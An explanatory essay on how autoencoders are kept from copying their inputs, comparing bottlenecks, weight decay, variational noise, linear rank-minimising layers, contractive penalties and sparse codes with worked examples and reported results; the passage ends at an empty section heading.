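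The problem gets worse when one network has to cover many kinds of product. Hoang and colleagues argue that the network then has to reconstruct such a wide range of normal appearances that copying becomes an attractive solution. If designers restrict the code too much, however, the network mixes up the products and may rebuild one with the appearance of another.

Detection has improved a good deal in this harder setting. Hoang and colleagues compare ten systems on MVTec AD, a standard set of photographs of industrial products, with each system using one model for all the products. UniAD, which You and colleagues proposed in 2022, scores 96.5 out of 100 for ranking defective images above normal ones, and BoRAD scores 99.1. The gap is wider for marking defective pixels, where average precision is 43.4 for UniAD and 56.0 for BoRAD. During training, BoRAD pulls its internal features towards a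 learned set of typical normal patterns, which is meant to keep those features from encoding the details of a defect.

These scores measure entire systems, so the gains can't all be credited to less copying. Hoang and colleagues do report separate diagnostics in which less of the anomaly appeared in the reconstruction. *Statistical Non-linear Reconstruction Loss for Image Anomaly Detection* (2026) attributes part of the remaining problem to the error measure, because a few large errors can dominate the usual squared distance.

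Many of these systems try to stop copying by damaging the input, for example by hiding parts of it or adding noise. According to *ShortcutBreaker* (2025), noise is often not enough in complex settings, possibly because training on varied images makes the network robust to it. The paper's method adds a low-rank bottleneck, which forces the features through fewer independent dimensions.

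## What does a bottleneck force the code to keep?

The oldest way to stop an autoencoder from copying is to make its code narrower than its input. A linear autoencoder with a code of width k can only produce outputs in a flat subspace of k dimensions. In the plane with k = 1, every output lies on one line, so the network cannot reproduce a cloud that spreads in both directions. Nonlinear layers can bend the line into a curve, but no continuous encoder can give every point in the plane its own number, so some different points must share a code. (A finite training set is another matter, because the lookup solution needs only one unit.)

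The loss then depends on which line the network uses. Suppose it makes an angle α with the diagonal. The best reconstruction of a point is the nearest point on the line, and the average squared error over the cloud is

9 sin²α + cos²α = 1 + 8 sin²α.

The error is smallest at α = 0, where the network keeps 9 of the total variance of 10 and loses 1. Roweis and Brody (1999), in *Linear Heteroencoders*, extend this argument to any number of dimensions by looking at two directions at a time. Whenever the subspace misses part of a high-variance direction and includes part of a lower-variance one, turning the subspace towards the high-variance direction lowers the error. The best subspace therefore contains the k principal components with the largest variances, and the remaining error is the sum of the other variances.

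Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, proved that every point where the gradient vanishes is either a global minimum or a saddle, from which the error falls in some direction. For the cloud, the saddles are the line across the diagonal, with error 9, and the all-zero network, with error 10. They also showed that the error on a new input depends only on its distance from the subspace, so the network still copies everything inside the subspace. It reproduces (100, 100) perfectly, although the cloud has no points near it.

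### The subspace but not the axes

The theorem fixes the product W′W but leaves W largely undetermined. As with the wider codes, we can multiply the code by any invertible k×k matrix and undo the multiplication in the decoder. If k = 1, this changes only the sign and scale of the code. If k = 50, the matrix has 2,500 free entries. If the cloud had a third dimension with variance 0.1, a code of width 2 would drop that dimension, but its two units could still be the near-duplicates with correlation 0.994 from the earlier example.

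Baldi and Hornik expected gradient descent to end with a rather random-looking mixture of the principal components. They use this to explain why earlier simulations had not revealed the link to principal components, and why the hidden units seemed to contribute equally. Their explanation fits what Cottrell and colleagues saw in their image-compression network and supports the Cottrell group's conjecture about rotated components. Reconstruction error alone does not favor one set of axes over another, though *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (Kunin, Bloom and colleagues, 2019) shows that weight decay removes much of this freedom.

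### Nonlinear layers help only in the right places

Bourlard and Kamp (1988), in *Auto-association by multilayer perceptrons and singular value decomposition*, concluded that sigmoid nonlinearities in the code units are "useless" for improving on linear units. When the decoder is linear, this is because all the outputs lie in a flat subspace of k dimensions, whatever the encoder does. The best output for each input is the nearest point in that subspace, and a linear encoder already finds it. Roweis and Brody note that the result holds for an encoder with any number of nonlinear layers, as long as everything after the bottleneck is linear.

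This result concerns the lowest possible error, so a trained sigmoid network need not behave like principal component analysis. Vincent and colleagues call the principal subspace a likely outcome but arguably not the only one, and point out that cross-entropy changes the objective. Japkowicz et al. (2000), in *Nonlinear Autoassociation Is Not Equivalent to PCA*, found that networks with nonlinear hidden units can have low reconstruction error in several separate regions, whereas a linear autoencoder's error has only one flat valley. Having several such regions suits data that come in separate clusters.

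A network can get a lower squared error than principal components only if its decoder is nonlinear. A nonlinear decoder is enough for points on a parabola, because the encoder can pass on x₁ unchanged and the decoder can output x₁ and its square. In general, the network also needs a nonlinear layer before the bottleneck. Kramer (1991), in *Nonlinear Principal Component Analysis Using Autoassociative Neural Networks*, tested this on 100 points from a circle of radius 0.8. The angle alone describes each point, but no straight line fits the circle well. With one code unit, principal component analysis had a total squared error of 27.8, and a network whose only hidden layer was a sigmoid bottleneck had an error of 26.4. Adding a layer of four sigmoid units before the bottleneck and another after it cut the error to 0.348. The code unit then rose or fell steadily with the angle, although the network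 was never given the angle.

Kramer's second example, which was closer to engineering practice, simulated 25 runs of a chemical reactor, each described by 100 concentration measurements. Only the starting temperature and the amount of an impurity differed between runs. The error was 25.7 with two principal components and 1.32 with two nonlinear code units. When Kramer plotted the runs by their codes, they formed roughly the same map as when plotted by temperature and impurity, but rotated, so each code unit mixed the two. The code captured the right two-dimensional surface, but its axes were again arbitrary.

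### Deep autoencoders against principal components

Hinton and Salakhutdinov applied this idea to much larger networks in 2006, once layer-by-layer pretraining made them trainable. They began with images of curves, each drawn through three random points, so that six numbers determine all 784 pixels. Their encoder had layers of 400, 200, 100, 50 and 25 units before a six-unit code. After training on 20,000 images, it reconstructed new ones with an average squared error of 1.44. Standard principal component analysis had an error of 5.90 even with 18 components.

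For MNIST digits, the encoder had layers of 1,000, 500 and 250 units and a code of 30. The autoencoder's reconstruction error on test images was 3.00, compared with 13.87 for 30 principal components. A version of principal component analysis adapted to values between 0 and 1 had an error of 8.01, so a fair part of the improvement came from matching the decoder's outputs to the range of pixel values, and the rest came from the nonlinear layers.

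The gain was much smaller on patches of faces, where the error was 126 for the autoencoder and 135 for PCA. Hinton and Salakhutdinov had scaled the 625 pixels in each patch to an average variance of 1, so both methods lost about a fifth of the variance. They thought the autoencoder was better than this comparison suggests because it recovered more of the fine detail that people notice. They add in their supplement that squared pixel error is a poor measure of how similar two images look.

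On the curves, an encoder with three hidden layers before the code was only slightly better than one with a single hidden layer and about as many weights. Hinton and Salakhutdinov report that this advantage disappeared as the networks grew.

They also tested whether a narrow code was useful beyond reconstruction. They trained an autoencoder with a ten-number code on about 400,000 news stories, each described by the frequencies of 2,000 common word stems. When they searched for stories whose codes were similar to a new story's, the results shared its category more often than those found with latent semantic analysis, a standard method based on principal components. Training did not use the categories, so in this case the information the code kept for reconstruction also helped retrieval.

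### Why width is a poor measure of capacity

Width measures capacity well only if the network is linear, because a single real number can hold arbitrarily many digits. For example, a nonlinear encoder can take the point (4, 2), add 50 to each coordinate to keep all values positive, round the results to two decimals (54.00 and 52.00), and join the digits into the single code 54005200. A decoder can then split the digits and subtract 50 from each coordinate. The squared error is at most 0.00005 for any point in the cloud, so the network nearly copies its input through a bottleneck of width 1.

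Gradient descent is unlikely to find this code, since the encoder would have to approximate a very steep staircase function. But the example shows that the width of a deep autoencoder's code does not by itself limit how much the code stores. A wide code can also hold little information. Vincent and colleagues describe a sparse overcomplete code, in which most units are zero, as another kind of compressed code. Limiting the information in the code directly therefore seems more sensible than limiting its width.

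One way to limit the information in a code is to replace it with the nearest entry in a finite learned list, as autoencoders with quantised codes do. A code chosen from a list of 512 entries holds at most 9 bits, whatever the encoder does.

### Adding noise to the code

The variational autoencoder, introduced by Kingma and Welling, limits the information in its code by adding noise. For each input, the encoder computes a mean μ and a variance s² for every code unit. Each unit's value is drawn at random from a bell curve with that mean and variance, and the decoder has to reconstruct the input from these values. Small differences between codes disappear in the noise, so the encoder cannot pack the digits of several values into one unit.

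Noise alone would not be enough. If the noise has variance 1 and the diagonal coordinate is 4.24, the encoder can send 4,240 instead, and the noise does no harm. Training therefore adds a penalty for each unit,

½(μ² + s² − 1 − ln s²),

which is zero only if μ = 0 and s² = 1, the same values for every input. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the unit's bell curve is from a standard one. Sending 4,240 would cost about 9 million. The other part of the loss is the squared error divided by 2σ², where σ² is the variance of the noise that the model assumes around the decoder's output. A small σ² makes accurate reconstruction worth more.

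For a linear network and a bell-shaped cloud, we can work out the best solution exactly, and it matches probabilistic principal component analysis, which treats the data as a few hidden variables plus noise. The code keeps a principal direction with variance λ only if λ is larger than σ². It stores ½ ln(λ/σ²) nats about that direction (a nat is about 1.44 bits) and leaves an error of σ² along it. If σ² = 4, the code stores 0.41 nats about the diagonal coordinate and nothing about the other one, even if the network has two code units. If σ² = 10, it stores nothing, and the decoder always outputs the centre of the cloud.

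Researchers call this last outcome posterior collapse and have disagreed about its cause. *Posterior Collapse of a Linear Latent Variable Model* (2022) traces it to the μ² part of the penalty, which pulls the means of all inputs together. *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* (2019) argues that the likelihood, the probability the model assigns to the data, often favours an empty code itself, and that much depends on σ². I don't think these explanations conflict for the cloud. The μ² term in the loss empties the code, but when σ² is 10, exact maximum likelihood would empty it too.

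### Equal likelihood, different codes

Models can also have the same likelihood even when their codes store very different amounts of information. With two code units and σ² = 1, the linear variational autoencoder stores 1.10 nats in its code, all of it about position along the diagonal, and its average squared error is 2. With σ² = 0.01, it stores 5.70 nats and the error is 0.02. Both models assign the cloud exactly the same likelihood because both describe a bell-shaped cloud with variances 9 and 1. The model with σ² = 1 accounts for the spread across the diagonal as noise in the decoder's output, while the model with σ² = 0.01 stores nearly all of that spread in the code.

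Alemi, Poole and colleagues (2017), in *Fixing a Broken ELBO*, made this point in general. They call the average penalty the rate R and the reconstruction part of the loss the distortion D, and show that

H − D ≤ I ≤ R,

where H is the entropy of the data and I the mutual information between input and code. Ordinary training of a variational autoencoder minimises D + R, whose negative is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO, a lower bound on the log-likelihood. With sufficiently flexible networks, every combination with D + R = H is equally good. At one end, R = H and D = 0, so the code holds everything. At the other, R = 0 and the decoder models the data without using the code.

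With a powerful decoder, a model can learn to leave its code empty. Some image decoders predict each pixel from the pixels already produced, and can learn what digits look like without using the code. Alemi and colleagues first showed the effect on artificial data generated from a hidden binary variable that shared 0.5 nats of information with the observations. Ordinary training matched the distribution of the data but stored only 0.0002 nats in the code. When they trained the same model to reach a rate of 0.5 nats, it matched the distribution equally well, and its codes formed two clusters matching the two hidden values. They could choose that target because they knew how the data had been generated, which is rarely the case with real data.

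They then trained one architecture on MNIST with the loss D + βR, varying the weight β on the rate R. Ordinary training has β = 1. The sum D + R in the table is the negative ELBO, so lower is better.

| β | Rate R (nats) | Distortion D (nats) | D + R | Reconstructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 0.0004 | 80.6 | 80.6 | unrelated to the input |
| 1.00 | 6.2 | 74.1 | 80.3 | right digit and stroke width, other details differ |
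| 0.15 | 120.3 | 8.1 | 128 | digit and writing style both kept |
| 0.10 | 156 | 4.8 | 161 | nearly perfect |

The models in the first two rows have almost the same ELBO, but one ignores its input and the other stores about 9 bits, which is enough to identify the digit (3.3 bits) and record something about how the writer drew it. Of the 12 architectures trained with β = 1, at most one kept only this kind of information. The others either had empty codes or also stored most of the detail.

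Neither the likelihood nor the ELBO shows whether a code holds any information, so Alemi and colleagues recommend reporting the rate R and the distortion D separately. The rate does not show which information the code holds, though. They judged that by looking at reconstructions and did not test the codes with classifiers.

### Letting training find the width

A plain bottleneck requires choosing k in advance. Jing, Zbontar and LeCun (2020), in *Implicit Rank-Minimizing Autoencoder*, instead start with a wide code and let training narrow it. They insert several square weight matrices between the encoder and the decoder, with no nonlinear function between them. These matrices multiply into a single matrix, so they don't expand what the network can compute, but they change the path gradient descent takes.

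Suppose, as a simplification, that a direction of the code passes through four matrices and each multiplies it by the same weight w. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the product of the other three, w³. For the same error signal, a direction with w = 0.5 then gets an update 125 times as large as a direction with w = 0.1. Strong directions grow quickly and reduce the error, often before the weak ones have moved much. The code therefore ends up with few active directions, meaning it has low rank.

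Jing and colleagues tested this with a 32-unit code on images of a coloured square or circle. Seven numbers determine each image: three for colour, two for position, one for size and one for shape. With two extra matrices, the trained code varied in close to seven directions and the reconstructions were excellent. With penalties on the size of its activations, the code varied in many more directions. Four extra matrices seem to have been too many, since Jing and colleagues do not list that version among those with excellent reconstructions.

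Three further experiments indicate that the effect comes from training. Fixing the extra matrices at their random starting values weakened the effect, as did making all the matrices share the same weights. Putting nonlinear functions between the matrices eliminated it.

They then froze encoders trained on MNIST and trained a small nonlinear classifier on the codes. The table gives its test error in percent for different numbers of labelled digits. The last row is for a network of the same architecture trained only on the labels.

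| Method | 100 labels | 1,000 | 10,000 | 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 30.2 | 10.6 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| Variational autoencoder | 21.7 | 5.1 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Extra linear layers | 10.2 | 3.8 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| Labels only | 25.1 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.8 |

With 100 labels, the autoencoder with extra layers had a third of the plain autoencoder's error, and the plain autoencoder did worse than no pretraining. With all 60,000 labels, the two autoencoders did equally well. This is roughly what one would expect if a narrow code mainly makes the information easier to find, since a classifier with plenty of labels can find it anyway. But the variational autoencoder, which used its whole code, did better than the autoencoder with extra layers when there were 10,000 or more labels, so low rank is not the only property that makes a code useful.

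### The assumption behind a narrow code

Under squared error, a limited code keeps what accounts for the most variance in the data. Kramer wrote that preserving information "assures that the selected features will be useful in most situations". One counterexample is the task of telling which side of the diagonal a point lies on. Neither the best code of width 1 nor the code of a variational autoencoder with σ² = 4 helps with this task.

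Variance also depends on the units of measurement. If we record x₁ in millimetres instead of centimetres, its values become ten times as large. The first principal component then lies less than 5 degrees from the x₁ axis, so the best one-number code is almost x₁ alone. Changing the units changes what the bottleneck keeps, even though the points and the questions we might ask about them are the same.

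For images, the assumption is that the patterns that change the most pixels by the largest amounts are the ones that matter. Results on some tasks support this, as they did for words in sorting news stories, but evidence from object recognition often supports it less. Michelucci's eight-number code shows that the assumption can fail even for digits. The stroke that closes the top of a 9 covers only a few pixels, so getting it wrong adds little to the squared error, and the network reconstructs a 4 as a 9.

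## What does weight decay change?

Weight decay limits an autoencoder without narrowing its code. It adds a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, so training minimises

(average of ‖x − x̂‖²) + λ(‖W‖² + ‖W′‖²),

where ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared entries of W and the number λ sets the strength of the penalty. People use weight decay on most neural networks, usually to reduce overfitting. In an autoencoder it also separates solutions that have the same reconstruction error.

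The principal-coordinate code and the skewed code from the plane both copy the cloud exactly. The squared weights of the principal-coordinate code add up to 2 in the encoder and 2 in the decoder, a total of 4. Those of the skewed code, with rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), add up to 7 and 7, a total of 14, so any λ above zero gives the skewed code a higher loss. Kunin and colleagues point out that, among all pairs of matrices that undo each other, those with the smallest total have a rotation or reflection as the encoder and its transpose as the decoder. The raw coordinates therefore give the same loss as the principal ones.

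With weight decay, a network that copies its input exactly has a loss of at least 4λ, which is 8 if λ = 2. The network can get a lower loss by copying less.

### A threshold for each direction

Take one direction in which the data have variance v, and suppose a single code unit handles it, with encoder weight a and decoder weight c. The network multiplies every position along this direction by p = ca, and the direction adds

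v(1 − p)² + λ(a² + c²)

to the loss. For a given p, the sum a² + c² is smallest when a = c, and it is then 2p. That leaves v(1 − p)² + 2λp, which has its minimum at

p = 1 − λ/v.

If v is below λ, the loss increases as p rises from 0, so it is lowest at p = 0 and the code does not represent that direction.

Kunin and colleagues proved that this calculation holds for linear autoencoders in any number of dimensions, provided that the code is wide enough for the directions it keeps. (They add up the error over the examples instead of averaging it, so with n examples their λ has to be n times as large for the same effect.) The main step is to show that the decoder is the transpose of the encoder wherever the gradient vanishes. Write S for the covariance matrix of the data and C for (I − W′W)S. Setting both gradients to zero gives λW = W′ᵀC and λW′ᵀ = WC, and subtracting these equations gives

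(W − W′ᵀ)(C + λI) = 0.

C is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, so C + λI is invertible and W must equal W′ᵀ. Without the penalty, W and W′ need not be transposes of each other.

The effect of weight decay depends on penalising the encoder and decoder separately. If we penalise only their product, with λ‖W′W‖², each direction adds v(1 − p)² + λp² to the loss, and the best value of p is v/(v + λ), which is never zero. Near p = 0 the product penalty is almost flat, so keeping a little of every direction adds almost nothing to the penalty, whereas the separate penalty rises at the constant rate 2λ. The product penalty also leaves the code as arbitrary as before, because it depends only on W′W.

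The table compares the solutions for the cloud with λ = 2 and a code of width 2. The last row is the plain bottleneck of width 1.

| Constraint | Factor along the diagonal | Factor across it | Average squared error | Output for (4, 2) | Output for (3, −3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0 | (4, 2) | (3, −3) |
| Separate penalty | 0.78 | 0 | 1.44 | (2.33, 2.33) | (0, 0) |
| Product penalty | 0.82 | 0.33 | 0.74 | (2.79, 2.12) | (1, −1) |
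| Width 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | (3, 3) | (0, 0) |

In a linear autoencoder, weight decay works as a soft bottleneck. It keeps every direction with variance above λ, up to the width of the code, and shrinks the ones it keeps, whereas a bottleneck of width k keeps k directions whatever their variances. With λ = 0.5 the network keeps both directions of the cloud and scales them by 0.94 and 0.5. With λ = 9 or more it always outputs the centre. The threshold is the same as in the linear variational autoencoder, with λ in place of the noise variance σ².

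Weight decay also has the bottleneck's weakness of ranking directions by variance. Once λ reaches 1, the code loses the information about which side of the diagonal a point lies on. When λ is below 1, the code keeps that information, and a linear probe trained on plenty of labels can compensate for the shrinkage with larger weights. Such a probe is therefore unaffected until weight decay removes a direction.

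### The axes, eventually

Reconstruction error determines only the subspace a linear autoencoder learns, not the principal directions within it. Yet in a 2018 paper, Plaut claimed, with a theorem and experiments, that one can recover those directions from a trained linear autoencoder. Kunin and colleagues began with this contradiction and found that Plaut's code used weight decay. The theorem was wrong and Plaut retracted it, but the experimental results were correct.

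Even so, a single code unit need not correspond to a principal direction. When λ is the same for every unit, the code can still be rotated, because rotation doesn't change the sum of squared weights. The principal directions are the singular vectors of the decoder, which a small singular value decomposition can find after training. On 10,000 MNIST digits with a code of width 9, only the separate penalty produced a decoder whose singular vectors matched the principal directions.

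In the plane with λ = 2, the rotation can make the two code units duplicates, each holding 0.62 times the diagonal coordinate. The squared weights then have the same sum as when one unit holds 0.88 times the coordinate and the other is zero. Weight decay therefore removes one direction of the data but can leave both code units in use.

In *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually* (2020), Bao, Lucas and colleagues removed the rotation by giving each code unit its own weight decay strength λ. The unit with the smallest λ then has to take the direction with the largest variance, the unit with the next smallest λ takes the direction with the next largest variance, and so on. They proved that every local minimum of this loss is a global minimum, where each unit encodes one principal component, in order.

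Gradient descent quickly finds the right subspace but takes a long time to reach the right rotation within it, because the loss hardly depends on which unit holds which direction. If the two units have weight decay strengths λ = 0.4 and 0.6, the loss for the cloud is 1.62 with the right assignment and 1.80 with the units swapped, compared with 10 for a network with all weights at zero.

Bao and colleagues measured how narrow the valley is with the condition number, the ratio between the steepest and the flattest curvature at the minimum. For a code of width k that keeps variances v₁ > … > v_k, it is at least

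2(k − 1)(v₁ − v_k)[(v₂ − v_k) + … + (v_{k−1} − v_k)] / (v₁v_k),

even with the best possible choice of penalties. If the variances are k, k − 1, …, 1, this is about 580 for k = 10 and 6,200 for k = 20, and the number of steps that plain gradient descent needs grows roughly in proportion. On artificial data with 1,000 dimensions, the networks with wide codes had not come close to the principal axes after 50,000 passes through the data. A common optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, Adam, helped but did not remove the problem. Adding a term to each update that explicitly rotates the code was much faster.

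The reconstruction error is already low when the slow phase begins, so it barely reflects these changes. Someone using the training curve to decide when to stop would stop long before the units converged to separate directions.

### What survives with nonlinear units

Kunin's formulas depend on the network being linear. For ReLU units there is a close counterpart in the very wide networks with tied weights that Nguyen analysed, which copy bell-shaped data exactly if there is no penalty. With weight decay, such a network multiplies each direction by 1 − 2λ/v and deletes those with v below 2λ. The 2 has a simple source. The four-unit ReLU copy of the plane spends two units on each number, so its squared weights add up to 8 instead of 4. (Nguyen's network has no constants b, which could otherwise keep a ReLU unit switched on.)

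In one of Nguyen's simulations, the data had 500 dimensions, 50 with variance 1.5 and 450 with variance 0.1. With λ = 0.4 the threshold was 0.8, and the network kept the 50 strong directions and dropped the rest, as expected. Because the starting weights were large, the reconstruction error fell at first and then rose again as training slowly removed the weak directions.

I know of no such formula for nonlinear autoencoders in general. In experiments, Vincent and colleagues found that an overcomplete autoencoder trained with weight decay did not learn recognisable filters, and Steck reports poor results for weight decay on recommendation data.

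A recent result for sparse autoencoders, which allow only a few code units to be active for any input, is more favourable. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, trained them on the 512-number internal activations of a small language model, with 16,384 code units and at most 40 active at once. A small weight penalty drove about 90% of the units to zero and left 1,699. Among the surviving units, the share of learned features that reappeared when the researchers retrained from other random weights rose from under 2% to about 35%. They suspect that most of the gain comes from having fewer units, and that an ordinary sparse autoencoder with about 1,500 units would learn similar features, but they did not train one to check.

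By contrast, *SplInterp* (2025) reports that weight decay had only a very minor effect on the test loss of sparse autoencoders. The two experiments had different set-ups, but their results are compatible because a penalty can greatly change which features a network learns while barely changing its reconstruction error.

### Small encoder, large decoder

The sigmoid copy of the plane pairs encoder weights of 0.1 with decoder weights of 40. Trained networks find solutions of this kind. Refinetti and Goldt (2022), in *The dynamics of representation learning in shallow, non-linear autoencoders*, studied networks with a narrow code of S-shaped units and separate encoder and decoder weights. The weights first lined up with the leading principal components. Then the encoder weights shrank, the decoder weights grew, and the error approached that of principal component analysis. The decoder weights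 grew roughly with the sixth root of training time, so doubling them took about 64 times as much training. This slow growth fits Bengio's suggestion that early stopping had kept the first overcomplete autoencoders from copying.

Weight decay on both matrices blocks this route because it penalises the large decoder weights. Even with λ as small as 0.01, the decoder weights of 40 add 32 to the loss, more than three times the error of a network that always outputs the centre of the cloud. A penalty on the encoder alone encourages copying, because the network can lower the penalty towards zero by shrinking the encoder weights and enlarging the decoder weights, which also improves the copy.

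Tied weights prevent this because the encoder and decoder share the same weights, so the network cannot shrink one set and enlarge the other. Jedryszek and Crook prevent it by fixing the length of each unit's decoder weights at 1, so their penalty acts only on the encoder.

Tying the weights can make reconstruction worse, though. In Refinetti and Goldt's experiments, tied networks with S-shaped activation functions hardly did better than chance, and on small greyscale photographs a tied network with five code units did worse than a single principal component. These networks had far fewer code units than inputs. Nguyen's very wide tied networks reconstructed their data well, so the harm seems to depend on the width of the code.

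### Penalising sensitivity instead of weights

In a linear network, small weights also limit how much the output can change when the input changes a little. Fumero, Moschella and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Latent Space Dynamics of Neural Models*, note that the connection is less direct for nonlinear networks, although the effect persists in practice. The contractive autoencoder penalises the sensitivity itself. Rifai, Vincent and colleagues (2011), in *Contractive Auto-Encoders*, take the derivative of every code unit h_j with respect to every input coordinate x_i, square these derivatives and add them up at each training example:

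‖J(x)‖² = Σⱼ Σᵢ (∂hⱼ/∂xᵢ)².

For a sigmoid unit the slope of the curve is h_j(1 − h_j), and the chain rule multiplies it by the weight from x_i, so the penalty is

‖J(x)‖² = Σⱼ (hⱼ(1 − hⱼ))² Σᵢ Wⱼᵢ².

Computing the contractive penalty takes about as long as computing the reconstruction error. For a linear encoder, the derivative of h_j with respect to x_i is the weight W_ji, so the penalty becomes ‖W‖², which is weight decay on the encoder. With tied weights, this is half as strong as weight decay on both the encoder and decoder, because it counts each weight once instead of twice. A contractive penalty of strength 4 on the cloud therefore gives the same factors, 0.78 and 0, as weight decay with λ = 2.

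The same loophole exists here, since making the encoder weights ten times smaller makes the penalty about 100 times smaller. Rifai and colleagues therefore tied the encoder and decoder weights in all their experiments.

With sigmoid units, the contractive penalty differs from weight decay because it depends on the input. A unit with an activation of 0.5 is on the steepest part of its curve. At 0.95 the unit is saturated, meaning that its curve is nearly flat, and the same weights add about 1/28 as much to the penalty. A contractive autoencoder can therefore keep large weights if most units are saturated at most training examples.

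The penalty alone would be smallest for a code that never changes. The reconstruction error prevents this, since the decoder has to tell neighbouring training examples apart. The code therefore has to stay sensitive to the directions in which neighbouring examples differ, but it can ignore the others. The linear case also keeps some directions over others, but here those directions can vary from point to point. For data along a curve, they could follow the curve.

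Rifai and colleagues used each kind of autoencoder to pretrain a network with 1,000 hidden units on MNIST digits, then fine-tuned it on the labels. The sensitivity in the table is the average of ‖J(x)‖ over held-out digits before fine-tuning. A unit counts as saturated if its activation is below 0.05 or above 0.95.

| Pretraining | Test error | Sensitivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Saturated units |
|---|---|---|---|
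| Plain autoencoder | 1.78% | 17.5 | 50% |
| Weight decay | 1.68% | 5.0 | 13% |
| Gaussian noise added to the input | 1.18% | 0.86 | 18% |
| Contractive penalty | 1.14% | 0.73 | 86% |

Weight decay reduced the plain autoencoder's mistakes on the 10,000 test digits from 178 to 168, while the contractive penalty reduced them to 114. On small greyscale photographs of ten kinds of object, the error rates were 55.5% for the plain autoencoder, 55.0% with weight decay and 47.9% with the contractive penalty. Weight decay reduced the code's sensitivity to the input by a factor of 3.5 on the digits, but it may have done so equally in all directions, including those that a classifier needs.

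Rifai and colleagues say that low sensitivity correlates strongly with low classification error, but the correlation isn't perfect. An autoencoder trained on digits with some pixels set to zero was more sensitive than the one with weight decay (7.9 against 5.0), yet had a lower error, 1.57%. Any network that ignores its input has a sensitivity of zero, so the measure is only useful when reconstruction is also good.

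Another experiment compared two stacked contractive layers with three-layer networks of other types on seven harder problems, such as rotated digits and digits over photographs. The contractive networks had the lowest error on four, although on one of these the difference was only 21.54% against 21.59%. On digits with random noise in the background, they did much worse than a stack of restricted Boltzmann machines, with 10.9% error against 6.7%.

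Further measurements suggest that the contraction is local, as intended. In most of the models, the code became less sensitive to changes in the input further from a training example, because more units saturated. With the contractive penalty, the code was least sensitive close to the examples and became more sensitive further out, until saturation reduced its sensitivity at about the largest distance between two training examples. Near an example, it also responded strongly to only a few directions, unlike the codes of the plain autoencoder and the one with weight decay.

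Being insensitive around the training examples has a possible drawback, because contraction also turns those examples into attractors. Fumero and colleagues trained 30 convolutional autoencoders with codes of 2 to 512 units. Those with the narrowest codes, up to 16 units, had attractors that looked most like individual training images, and they reconstructed new images worst. This is only indirect evidence, because the experiment varied code width and not the contractive penalty, but it suggests that a stronger constraint does not always protect against memorisation.

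The contractive penalty also covers only tiny changes to the training examples. A later version, the *Higher Order Contractive Auto-Encoder*, adds a penalty on how quickly the derivatives change, which keeps the features insensitive farther from each example.

Rifai and colleagues observe that sparse codes should also be insensitive to small changes in the input, even when the training objective doesn't penalize sensitivity. A sigmoid unit with a value close to 0 is on the flat left end of its curve, so these changes barely affect it, and most units in a sparse code have values close to 0 for any given input.

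## How does a sparsity penalty rule out copying?

The ReLU copy of an input with m coordinates needs about m active (nonzero) units, however many units the code has. A sparse autoencoder that allows only k active units, with k far below m, therefore cannot learn it. With a linear decoder, each choice of k units can reconstruct only inputs in a flat subspace of at most k dimensions, and a finite number of these subspaces cannot fill the input space.

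A bottleneck of width 10 has one ten-dimensional subspace, while a code of 1,000 units with 10 active has one for every way of choosing the 10 units, about 2.6 × 10²³ in total. Recording which units are active takes about 78 bits, and the code also holds their 10 values. Together these take far less space than the 784 pixel values of a digit, even though the code is wider than the image. A clustering method that turns on one unit out of 1,000 records only about 10 bits. Bengio and colleagues attribute the difference to reuse, since the same unit can take part in many combinations.

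Vincent and colleagues mention two other advantages of sparse codes. They can use more units for a complicated input than for a simple one. They should also be easier for a classifier to use, because in a dense compressed code, a change to one aspect of the input tends to change every number.

Even if only one unit may be active at a time, an autoencoder with enough units can nearly copy the cloud in the plane. Suppose four units point both ways along the diagonal and both ways across it. A point near the diagonal uses a diagonal unit, and (1, −1) uses a unit across it. If the cloud is bell-shaped, the average squared error is 0.73, compared with 1 for the best single line. With 100 units spaced evenly around the circle, still with one active, the error drops to about 0.003. The same 100 units would work for any other cloud in the plane.

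*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes the extreme case in a footnote, where an infinitely wide code with one active unit reconstructs everything perfectly and has no structure. Nobody will reach this limit with images, because the number of directions needed grows exponentially with the dimension of the input. Still, a low error at a small k is weaker evidence of structure if the code is very wide.

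### Sparse coding on natural images

Sparse codes are older than sparse autoencoders. In 1996 Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, described each image patch as a weighted sum of patterns and looked for patterns that would let a few weights describe each patch. Up to scaling constants, they minimised

‖x − Σᵢ aᵢφᵢ‖² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ),

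where φᵢ is a pattern, aᵢ its weight in the patch x, and S(a) is |a|, log(1 + a²) or −e^(−a²). All three choices favour concentrated weights. The weights (1, 1) and (1.41, 0) have the same sum of squares, but the sum of |a| is 2 for the first pair and 1.41 for the second.

Sparse coding has no encoder. For each patch, an algorithm holds the patterns fixed while it searches for the best weights, then adjusts the patterns slightly to reduce the remaining error.

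Olshausen and Field trained 192 patterns on 16×16 patches from ten photographs of the American northwest. After training, the vast majority of the patterns covered only a small part of the patch, had one orientation, and contained detail at a limited range of scales. Simple cells in the primary visual cortex of mammals respond to much the same patterns.

Principal components of natural images look quite different and spread over the whole patch. Olshausen and Field report that these components look identical after the images' phases are scrambled, which destroys the edges but keeps the amount of variation at each scale. Principal components depend only on correlations between pairs of pixels, which don't show where the edges are.

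The result also depended on preprocessing, because Olshausen and Field first filtered the photographs to even out the variance at different scales. Without this step, the squared error would have given most weight to the coarse variation in brightness. The error term therefore still ranks by variance, which also limits bottlenecks and weight decay. Their code also had fewer patterns than the patch has pixels, so this experiment alone doesn't show that sparsity works for overcomplete codes.

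Lee, Battle and colleagues (2006), in *Efficient sparse coding algorithms*, learned wider codes, with 512 patterns for image patches of 196 pixels. But the search for the weights is slow. Learning the patterns from 1,000 patches took about four minutes with their new algorithms and more than three and a half hours with the slowest combination of older ones. A sparse autoencoder replaces the search with a single pass through an encoder.

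### Penalties on the code

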